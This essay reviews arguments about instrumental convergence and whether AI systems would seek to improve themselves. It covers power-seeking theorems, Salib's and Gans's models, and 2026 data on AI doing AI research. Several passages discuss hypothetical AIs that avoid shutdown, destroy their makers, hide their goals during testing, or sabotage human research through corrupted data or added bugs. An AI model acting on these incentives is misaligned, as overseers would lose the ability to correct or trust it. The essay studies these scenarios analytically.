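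Most of this argument is about how often high intelligence appears, not how long a species lasts once it has it. Sagan addressed the second question. He argued that large asteroids hit planets from time to time, so a civilisation must eventually learn to detect and deflect them or be destroyed, and natural selection would leave only civilisations with advanced technology. Mayr called this unrealistic and asked how the survivors of earlier impacts could have been selected for skill in electronics. His objection would be fair if Sagan's argument required impacts to produce that skill, but it requires only that they eliminate civilisations without it.

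Mayr added that civilisations on Earth have always been short-lived. This is poor evidence about extinction, because a people can survive the end of their civilisation, as the Maya did after abandoning their cities. The Neanderthals are a more relevant case, because they show that a large brain doesn't guarantee survival. They were a human species with brains about as large as ours, but they died out around 40,000 years ago, for reasons researchers still dispute.

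### Natural and human-made risks of extinction

Sagan put the chance of a civilisation-destroying impact at about 1 in 2,000 over the next century. The chance of extinction was lower, because some people might survive such an impact. Such estimates depend on how many large asteroids there are and how often they hit. Since Sagan wrote, astronomers have tracked nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide and found none likely to hit Earth in the next hundred years. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. Technology has therefore begun to protect the species, as Sagan expected.

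Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall took a different approach in 2019, estimating a limit on all natural risks together from how long humans have already lasted. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{14{,}000}\right)^{200{,}000} \approx 0.0000006$$

or less than one in a million. A yearly risk that high is therefore almost impossible to reconcile with our survival. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Over a century, this comes to a natural risk of less than about 0.11%. If one uses the much longer history of the whole human genus, the probable limit is about ten times lower.

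This reasoning may have the same flaw as that of an AIXI-like agent that decides its work is safe because it hasn't died yet. Only a species that has survived can examine its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that this was unlikely to change their limits much. Their results also agree with evidence that doesn't depend on our survival, such as how long other mammal species typically last.

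We can learn very little from the method about dangers that people have created, because the record is so short. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. Even if they had carried a 1% chance of human extinction every year, we would have had a 45% chance of surviving this long. By the same 10% standard, our survival shows only that the yearly risk is probably below about 3%, and a risk near 3% would still be very high.

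Estimates of human-made risk therefore rest mainly on judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the three researchers who calculated the natural limit, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6. He attributed almost all of that to human activity, including 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and put all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000. These figures cover more than extinction, because an *existential catastrophe* can also be a permanent collapse that leaves some people alive. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

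In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 6% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments and still disagreed, particularly about AI. The specialists gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction, and the superforecasters gave it about 0.4%. The specialists may have chosen their work because they already feared the dangers they study. The superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, which may be poor preparation for predicting an unprecedented event. Both groups also answered before most of the recent progress in AI.

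Even the superforecasters' 1% is about nine times the probable upper limit on natural risk per century. The limit is calculated from a long record, while the 1% is a guess about new dangers, so the exact ratio means little. But natural dangers would be the greater threat only if people were greatly overestimating the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI.

### How longer lives can go with a less secure species

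Sagan remarked that the civilisation with radio telescopes has also been at the forefront of weapons technology. The same abilities let people make both vaccines and dangerous viruses. The benefits of these abilities may far outweigh the risks for any one person, but perhaps not for the species.

Suppose each person in a society has a 1% chance of dying in any year, independently of everyone else. Scientific advances then halve that risk but also create a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills everybody. Each person's yearly risk of death falls to about 0.6%, so everyone can expect to live longer. Births could previously replace the dead indefinitely, but the society now has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years (0.999<sup>1000</sup>).

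In this example, a person who cares mainly about their own life would be right to accept the new science, even knowing what it does to the society's future. Someone who cares about people living centuries later might refuse it, or accept it only with measures to prevent the disaster. More intelligence could help design those measures, but people would still have to agree to use them.

High test scores don't make an individual a danger to the species. Nuclear weapons came from accumulated knowledge, industry and rivalry between states, and no one could have built one alone. The Scottish studies therefore support P1 for individuals in peacetime but not for humanity as a lineage. Humanity's long survival before modern technology doesn't support P1 for the lineage either, because it provides almost no evidence about dangers that are less than a century old.

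## Self-improvement as a means to other goals

Even if intelligence usually helps an agent, becoming more intelligent may not be worth the effort. A chess player might win more games after another year of study, but that year of study can't help in a game that starts tonight. C1, the conclusion that a capable agent will seek self-improvement, therefore depends on P1 together with P2 (survival and ability serve almost any goal) and P3 (a capable agent will see this and can improve itself without giving up too much).

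### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems would have a drive to model and improve themselves. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless its designers counteract it. Bostrom thinks the word wrongly suggests an urge, and points out that people file tax returns without having a drive to do so.

In a talk on the paper, Omohundro applied the argument to a robot that wants to win at chess:

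1. The robot takes whatever actions it expects to win the most games, and some of the actions open to it would change its own software or hardware.
2. A good move helps in one game, but a better search algorithm helps in every later game.
3. A bad change also lasts, especially one that alters the robot's goals, so the robot has reason to study its own design before it changes anything.
4. Later versions of the robot will change themselves too, so it has reason to state its present goals clearly enough for them to follow.

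Omohundro also expects such a system to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever and never be better off. Competition in business and in evolution creates pressure to fix only the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit. A system that can inspect itself could look for all its weaknesses, if the search doesn't use too many resources.

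This gives the robot a reason to get better at chess, which isn't the same as becoming more intelligent. A chess program that searches twice as fast may be no better at anything else. The argument leads to C1 only if improving general ability is a good way to win at chess, compared with getting a faster processor or a larger library of openings.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) raises a more basic objection. A chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities that its designers told it to search. The program searches only chess positions, so no amount of computing power would lead it to consider buying a new computer. This objection works for ordinary chess programs but not for a system that can also write code or order equipment, and the essay anticipates that answer.

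### When Bostrom expects little self-improvement

Bostrom argues that many kinds of agent should want to reason better, because better reasoning leads to better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals. But he sees no general reason for an agent to seek improvements it can't use. For example, a bookmaker can take money from someone whose probabilities are inconsistent by offering several bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. Someone who never bets has little to fear from this and may save effort by leaving the inconsistency alone.

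Bostrom lists several conditions that make extra intelligence less valuable. The agent may have reliable expert advice. The improvement may take too much time, effort, storage or computing power. The agent may prefer not to know something, or others may treat it worse if it knows more, as the investor did with the well-informed partner. The sea squirt is an extreme case. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

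At the other extreme, Bostrom describes an agent whose goals have no natural limit and which could become the first *superintelligence*, an agent far more intelligent than any human. Being first might let it shape the whole future to suit its preferences, so it would value self-improvement very highly. Most agents fall between this one and the sea squirt, and whether self-improvement is worthwhile for them depends on how much they would gain and lose by it.

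### A one-hour task and a hundred-year task

Suppose two identical agents translate documents at one page a minute. One has an hour to work and the other has a hundred years, and each wants to translate as many pages as it can. Either can stop for half an hour to install an upgrade that makes it 50% faster.

The agent with an hour would translate 45 pages with the upgrade and 60 without it, so it should start translating at once. The agent with a hundred years would translate about 79 million pages with the upgrade and 53 million without it, so it should install the upgrade. Both agents understand equally well that speed is useful, and the best choice differs only because one has much longer to work.

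In general, if an agent has time T left and an upgrade takes time c and raises its speed by a fraction g, the upgrade pays when

$$(T-c)(1+g) > T, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad T > \frac{c\,(1+g)}{g}$$

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, makes the same point that an efficiency improvement uses resources once but benefits the system for as long as it lasts. But the agent also has to know when to stop improving. Suppose the hundred-year agent can make further upgrades that take a year each, and each raises its speed by half as much as the one before.

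| Upgrade | Increase in speed | Years needed for it to pay | Years left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 11 | 100 | Upgrade |
| Second | 5% | 21 | 99 | Upgrade |
| Third | 2.5% | 41 | 98 | Upgrade |
| Fourth | 1.25% | 81 | 97 | Upgrade |
| Fifth | 0.625% | 161 | 96 | Work |

The agent spends four years on these upgrades and 96 on translation, and translates 15% more pages than if it had skipped all four. It never again has reason to improve itself, although a fifth upgrade would still make it faster.

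Even on a long task, an upgrade may not be worth it to an impatient agent. Suppose the agent values each year's pages at 90% of the previous year's. All the years after the first are then worth nine times as much as the first, so writing 10% more pages in those years is worth 0.9 of a year's work. The first upgrade takes a full year, so the agent should refuse it. The calculation is the same for a patient agent that has a 10% chance each year of being replaced.

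A quicker method can also remove the reason for self-improvement. If a specialist dictionary would give the agent the same 10% increase after a day's work, and the two increases can't be combined, a year-long upgrade is a waste of time. An agent also doesn't need much intelligence for a simple errand. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so pausing to improve itself would delay the delivery.

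Bostrom argues that a limited goal doesn't guarantee limited effort. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use extra resources to recount them, in case it had made a mistake. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue if it had nothing better to do and the checks used up nothing it valued. But even a slight preference for saving electricity would eventually stop this agent.

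Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, derives a similar condition from Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. In Aristotle's example, a saw has to be iron if it is to cut, but no one has to have a saw. Fourie argues that instrumental goals likewise become necessary to an AI system when people give it an end that it pursues over a long period in a particular environment.

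### Theorems about resources and options

Several researchers have tried to prove P2 mathematically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, imagine a universe divided into regions. An agent acts in every region at each step, and its actions can use up or produce resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it always finds the best strategy.

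Suppose the agent doesn't care about one region, and can extract at least as many resources there as the extraction uses. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy exploits that region. The same is true if the agent cares about the region but would gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

In the simplest example, each region is a row of bits and the agent wants them set to 1. It can destroy a bit to get one unit of energy, and use that unit to change a 0 to a 1 somewhere else. If a 1 is worth 2 to the agent in one region and 5 in another, the agent will destroy a 1 in the first region to change a 0 to a 1 in the second.

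These theorems support the claim that resources serve many goals, but they have little relevance to self-improvement because they assume an agent that always finds the best strategy. Such an agent has nothing to gain from better reasoning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their model can represent death and greater intelligence only crudely, for example by letting the agent act at every step instead of once every hundred. They suggest that an agent modeled with limited reasoning might have a reason to seek computing power or become more rational, but they don't build such a model.

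Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied what is best for most goals. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives a reward. It follows an *optimal policy*, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state *s* as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

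R(s) is the reward for being in *s*, V* is the most reward the agent can earn from *s* onwards, and γ is the discount factor, which represents the agent's patience. The formula averages over possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front converts total reward into an average per step.

Having more options gives an agent more power. Suppose, for example, that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets an average of 0.5 per step. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there gets an average of 0.67, the expected value of the higher of two random numbers.

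The same reasoning applies to being switched off. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle in any of 99 other states, with rewards assigned to the states at random. If it cares only about the long run, it prefers shutdown only when that state has the highest reward of all 100, which happens 1% of the time. But if it cares only about the next step, it compares shutdown with just one other state and is equally likely to prefer either, so it no longer tends to avoid shutdown.

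Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that this result depends on how one counts states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 999 states in the example above, it contains the best state 91% of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there.

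A defender of the theorem could say that a sensible agent would see little difference between one imaginary sheep and another. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what agents are likely to value, and the theorem was supposed to work without such an assumption. The theorem also does not support the part of P2 about ability, because an agent with an optimal policy already reasons as well as its task requires.

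### Agents with random goals

Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were sampled at random from all possible desires. No outcome is more likely than another to satisfy such an agent, and how much it values one outcome is independent of how much it values the others. The agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans.

Gallow finds that when the agent has more than two plans or makes a series of choices, it is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later. There is no general bias towards survival or self-improvement. The bias towards leaving less to chance might even count against upgrading, because an agent may be unable to predict what it would choose after an upgrade.

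A bias towards more choices can conflict with survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. If the game can last ten rounds, the agent has 11 possible plans, because it can take the safe option in any of the ten rounds or never take it. Ten of those plans begin with Russian roulette, so an agent equally likely to follow any of them will probably risk its life.

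One reader of Gallow's draft objected that the models contain no actions like gaining skills or resources. The reader argued that in a world with a million steps, most agents with random goals would first become more capable and then use their abilities to control what happens. Gallow answered that two biases would compete in such a world, because more plans begin with gaining power but those plans also leave more to chance. Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger. *The Veto Variable*, which relies on instrumental convergence, accepts that Gallow found no bias towards self-preservation and instead cites the biases towards stable desires and towards having more choices later.

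Tarsney gives better formal support for P2, using a model in which an agent faces a finite series of choices and maximises expected utility. The agent's goals are random in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be valuable to it, and any set of goals is possible except indifference to everything. It has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or give them a wider range of probabilities.

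Tarsney proves that if one situation offers every option another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the situation widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a living agent has other options besides doing nothing, which is the only option a dead agent has. An upgrade that lets the agent learn more from the evidence it already has also fits, since the agent can still ignore what it learns. This extends Good's theorem on free information to self-improvement.

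Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about survival partly because their agents can care about different things. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, and Tarsney treats being dead and being alive but idle as having the same effects. Gallow's agent may care which of the two it is, and may prefer to be dead. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself, but suggests that if we know nothing about its goals, it is just as likely to enjoy it. Agents with such preferences might therefore still seek power more often than not.

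Tarsney's results also show how an agent could accept a risk to gain greater ability. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 without an upgrade, 0.8 if the upgrade succeeds, and 0 if it fails. It should attempt the upgrade if the chance of failure is below 25%. If success would raise its utility only to 0.61, it should accept a chance of failure of no more than 1.6%.

These results don't apply to most real choices, because an agent that gains some options usually loses others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can solve this problem for every pair of situations. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can give any one outcome a 25% chance, and the other nine share the rest equally.

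| Agent's goal | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome (the other nine are worth 1) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Achieve one good outcome (the other nine are worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Which of two situations gives an agent more power can depend on the agent's goals. Likewise, an upgrade that improves planning but slows reactions will suit some goals and not others, so an observer can't predict whether an agent will want it without knowing something about its goals.

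### Random goals and designed goals

Designers don't choose an AI system's goals at random. Thorstad (2024) argues that theorems about most possible goals don't establish what designers will produce. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, for example, designers could give a high value to the region where people live. Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals.

Those who expect AI systems to seek power often reply that training can produce goals nobody intended. In a more recent paper, Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but argues that they come mostly from very simple systems and that language models understand instructions much better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to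 find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused and gave moral reasons.

That answer shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do over weeks of work with real tools. C1 also doesn't require bad goals. A medical AI with decent goals might want to reason better so that it could cure more patients. Thorstad's most relevant point against C1 is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing, and the example of the translation agents shows why.

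### Do improvements become harder to find?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that self-improvement is likely to slow because researchers find the easiest improvements first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving for decades because the industry kept adding researchers.

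An agent that improves itself might avoid this problem, since each upgrade could also make it better at producing the next. Suppose every upgrade makes it 10% faster at research. If each new upgrade requires 5% more work than the last, it will take about 5% less time, and progress will speed up. But if each requires 20% more work, it will take about 9% longer, and progress will slow down. Progress therefore speeds up only if ability grows faster than difficulty. Bloom's figures measure how difficulty grew for human researchers, whose abilities stayed much the same, so we can't tell from them what would happen when the researcher improves too.

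Small improvements can matter a great deal when agents compete repeatedly. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game against another has an 84% chance of winning a match of 101 games and a 99.9% chance of winning one of 1,001. Similarly, in Blume and Easley's model, a slight advantage in each period eventually gave one trader nearly all the wealth. An agent with rivals may therefore want an upgrade that would hardly be worth the effort if it had none.

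But advantages add up in this way only if a player can recover from losing. If a single defeat is fatal, the better player has a 0.25% chance of surviving ten games, compared with 0.1% for an equally matched player. The better player is about two and a half times as likely to survive, but is still almost certain to die.

### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today can do far more than people could 30,000 years ago, mainly because they have better tools and more knowledge rather than better brains. Similarly, a mediocre program that controls a bank's payments could have a much larger effect on the world than a brilliant one on an isolated computer.

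This distinction weakens the step from P2 to C1. If an agent wants power because it serves most goals, self-improvement is only one way to get it. A company's purchasing agent might achieve more by getting a larger budget, permission to sign contracts or a second copy of itself than by spending the same effort on better reasoning. If these alternatives take less effort, instrumental convergence predicts that the agent will seek them first.

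The usual reply is that intelligence helps an agent acquire all these other things. It can help the agent negotiate a budget, find a security flaw or invent a tool that nobody else has. How much it helps depends on what other agents control and whether they cooperate. Bostrom's argument that an agent would have a very strong interest in self-improvement assumes that the agent could gain a decisive lead over everyone else.

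Tarsney draws a similar distinction. An agent with a good chance of gaining almost complete control has reason to make large sacrifices and take large risks to get it, unless it expects to do very well without that control. If the agent has many powerful rivals, seeking power is usually risky and means giving up other things it may want, such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence is then much less useful for predicting what the agent will do.

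## Why an agent might decline to make itself smarter

Upgrading takes time and computing power, and it might also change an agent's goals. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that this risk gives most AI systems a good reason not to improve themselves, even when they could do it easily.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the standard argument that advanced AI threatens people and applies it to an AI that is deciding whether to build a better one:

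1. A more capable successor might have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
2. Whatever its goal, the successor will probably find resources and its own survival useful, and it will be better at securing them than its maker is.
3. *Alignment*, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its maker intends, is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.
4. An AI that understands all this will therefore hold back until it has solved alignment.

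Salib writes that such an AI would "fear" its successor, meaning only that it would act as if it did. The argument is consistent with P2, that survival and ability serve almost any goal. It contradicts the claim in P3 that an agent can raise its intelligence without unacceptable drawbacks.

### Three paperclip cases

In Salib's simplest case, a paperclip-making AI builds a more powerful AI and tells it to collect the world's steel. The steel-collector starts to take apart the hardware the paperclip-maker runs on. The paperclip-maker tries to switch it off, but the steel-collector destroys its maker first to keep itself running.

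The paperclip-maker could avoid that mistake by copying its own goal into the successor. But if that goal credits each AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for the same metal, and the successor will be the stronger competitor. Similarly, two people who each want to be the richest person in town are rivals because they share that ambition. A goal that counted every paperclip, whoever made it, would remove the conflict. Salib thinks training is unlikely to produce such a goal, because a system rewarded for paperclips made by others would learn very little about making its own.

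In the last case, either both AIs are rewarded by the same formula or the paperclip-maker retrains itself and becomes the successor, so there is no second score to compete over. Salib objects that a trained system may value something that coincided with reward during training instead of the formula itself, just as the chest-opening agent learned to collect keys. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Salib compares it to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but left them caring about food and sex.

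A system that earned its rewards by bending wire into paperclips might come to value bending. Its successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but by the first system's values it would be wasting metal. The first system can't easily prevent this by copying its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of numbers that nobody yet knows how to read.

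This last case matters most for self-improvement, but it is also the most speculative. It requires the two systems to learn goals that differ enough to conflict. If the first system valued paperclips even slightly for their own sake, it might accept some casting to get many more of them.

### Why the order of abilities matters

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognize the risk in doing so, and align the result.

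| Order of arrival | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself for a while, then pauses until it can align the result |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without a pause |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align the result |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both |
| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can |

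Salib expects an AI to see the risk before it learns to improve itself, and to learn that before it can align the result, because each task seems to include the one before it. To see the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it needs the same understanding plus expert knowledge of machine learning. Alignment is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build a capable AI with the right goals. Human abilities follow the same order, since most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment.

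If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, AIs would improve themselves without pausing. Salib finds even this reassuring, because people can already improve AI and so should be close to solving alignment too. But that assumes alignment is about equally hard for people and AIs. An AI might have methods that people lack, such as testing each change on thousands of copies of itself.

Salib concludes that progress will level off once AI systems reach roughly average human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". Competition might push them to improve themselves anyway, as it pushes companies, but Salib suggests that AIs could cooperate more easily than people, for instance by showing one another their code. They might also stop human researchers from building better systems by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. An AI that declined to improve itself could therefore still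 interfere with people a great deal.

### Gans's model of an AI that refuses power

Salib found only one earlier academic paper that formally examined whether AIs would have reason to improve themselves. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, used an economic model in which there is no law or trade, and any agent can take everything that a weaker agent owns. A paperclip-making AI starts with no power at all. Gans, an economist, makes two assumptions about it:

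- It can improve itself only by switching on other AIs, each with its own specialised goal.
- To gain power, it has to switch on an AI that specialises in gaining power.

Under these assumptions, Gans proves that the paperclip-maker will never switch on a power-seeking AI, because it would have the same problem with that AI that people have with the paperclip-maker. The AI would be stronger than its maker and would use everything it could take to become stronger still, leaving no metal for paperclips.

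A paperclip-making agent will switch on an AI that does research, because a researcher can't seize anything. Suppose the agent has 100 units of metal and makes one paperclip from each. A research AI that used up 10 units and doubled the number of paperclips per unit would raise output to 180. A power-seeking AI would seize the metal and reduce output to zero, so the agent won't switch one on. The research AI won't either, for the same reason.

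Gans's result is therefore about power more than intelligence, and it weakens C2 more than C1. His AI still seeks better methods, in line with C1, but it gets its materials through voluntary trade, and people are no worse off.

Gans argues that even a helper designed to gather resources and hand them to the paperclip-maker would keep accumulating power. It could never be certain it had finished, and switching itself off would be irreversible, so it would keep running in case its maker needed more. He admits, however, that his result fails if an AI can become more powerful by itself and commit its later self to its present goals. Such an AI might take everything. Salib doubts both of Gans's assumptions and tries to do without them.

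### When an agent should accept a change to itself

Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that how an agent would modify itself depends on how it judges its future. If it judges the future by the goals it will have at that time, it should give itself a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy. If it judges the future by its present goals and foresees how each change would affect its later behaviour, it will refuse any change that makes it serve those goals less well. If it uses its present goals but ignores those effects, it may change its goals by accident.

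Unlike the careful agent in that paper, Salib's agent doesn't know what a change will do, so it has to weigh the benefit against the risk. Suppose each upgrade lets a paperclip-maker produce 10% more, but has a 2% chance of replacing its goal with one that leads to no paperclips. Upgrading multiplies its expected output by 1.10 × 0.98, or about 1.08. If it wants as many paperclips as possible on average, it should accept the upgrade and, by the same calculation, every later one. After 50 upgrades, its expected output is about 43 times the original, but the chance that it still has its original goal is only 36%, and after 200 upgrades that chance is below 2%.

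An agent that mainly wants to be sure that somebody keeps making paperclips would stop making itself smarter much earlier. The risk of goal drift therefore gives some agents a strong reason for restraint and others hardly any, even if they all understand it equally well.

A successor's goals may also drift only partly from its maker's. A successor that worked ten times as fast and spent a fifth of its effort on its maker's goal would do twice as much for that goal as the maker could. Such a trade is unlikely to work in Salib's cases, because the successor would probably get rid of its maker.

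### Improvements that carry less risk

Readers of a shorter version that Salib posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objected that many improvements don't involve a new mind with new goals. An AI could install faster processors or more memory, connect itself to a calculator or a search engine, or train narrow AIs for particular jobs. It could make copies of itself that stop after one task and can't copy themselves. It could also retrain itself in small steps, checking its goals each time and keeping backups. One reader pointed out that people improve themselves with medication, meditation and practice, usually without worrying that they will become someone else.

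Salib agreed that some of these changes are less risky but doubted that they would transform what an AI can do. Very large increases in speed might change an AI's priorities, because the physical world would seem extremely slow to it. A copy with the goal "maximise the metal that I bend" would be a rival from the start, because "I" would refer to the copy. An AI whose goals had drifted wouldn't want to restore its backup.

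The point about backups is weaker if the old version stays in control. The old version could run the new one in isolation, test it and delete it if it failed, although a clever new version might hide its goals until the tests were over. Safe improvements might also achieve more than Salib allows. An AI that did research as well as a person but 50 times as fast could do a year's work on alignment in about a week. His argument gives a cautious AI good reason to start with the safest improvements, but a much weaker reason to refuse every improvement.

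### Agents that expect agreement or do not care

Some agents would have no reason to fear a successor. An AI that wanted only to cure diseases might welcome one that was better at it, even if the successor replaced it. Salib accepts that an AI that builds a successor might be glad to be replaced if the successor were perfectly aligned with it. An agent might also expect its successor to share its values because the same company will train both with similar methods, or because it believes any sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise the same moral truths. It could be wrong, but it would still go ahead.

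Other agents have no goals about what happens after their task ends. A coding agent whose only goal is to make a program run faster is indifferent to whether that program will later train the agent's replacement.

Restraint also has to be nearly universal to prevent improvement. If 100 agents can build a more capable successor and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. That agent is likely to underestimate the risk or not care about it, and selection may then favour agents like it. Salib responds that the first AIs able to improve themselves will be few and may be able to coordinate. But a company can run many copies of a capable model, and if one model refuses to do research, the company can retrain it or use another.

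### How much AI research AI systems do

In 2026, AI systems do a large and growing share of the work of building better ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company uses its own Claude models for this:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code written by Claude | A few per cent, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months before | 76%, May 2026 |
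| Average speed-up of a small AI training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| How often Claude proposed a better next step than the researcher had taken | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the same training program 4 times as fast. In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power, though their method didn't work as well on full-sized models.

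The comparison of next steps favors Claude because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a bad decision. When the researcher's decision had been good, another Claude model, acting as judge, preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. People still choose the problems and decide which results to trust.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in *Research acceleration* (2026). It says its systems can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure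 counts how long the agents run, so it doesn't mean they do the work of three people.

AI agents' abilities are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI systems could make a real discovery about how to train AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on specialised chips to invent a new training technique. It then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the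 human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and the technique seems to have relied on methods that Sol already knew.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, but progress has been exceptionally fast. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents do well mainly on tasks where success is easy to check.

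### Has progress levelled off?

AI capabilities are still improving. Anthropic reports that the length of software task an AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, where it used to double every seven. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

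The new models also speed up the people who use them. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make an AI training program run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Jack Clark, who helped write Anthropic's account, expects progress to speed up further, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*.

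Today's models can explain the risk Salib describes and do skilled AI research, yet they help to build their successors. Understanding the argument evidently isn't enough to make a system act on it. A defender of Salib's prediction could say that AI hasn't reached human level yet, since Salib defines that as doing every mental task as well as an average person. But Salib expected a plateau because an AI that understood the risk would hold back, and reported that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could already explain the risk.

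The better defence is that AIs have had little say in the matter, since people decide whether to train the next model and train current models to be helpful. The record is therefore evidence against any forecast that AI progress would slow down by itself at this stage, but it is little evidence of what an AI with long-term goals would do if it could choose freely.

### Being improved, helping to improve and wanting to improve

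Engineers can improve a system whatever its goals are, as they do when they retrain Claude on new data. A system can also help with that work because someone gave it the task. C1, however, predicts that a capable agent will seek greater intelligence because it serves the agent's own goals. Good evidence for C1 would be a system that worked to become smarter without being asked, or gave up something else it valued to do so.

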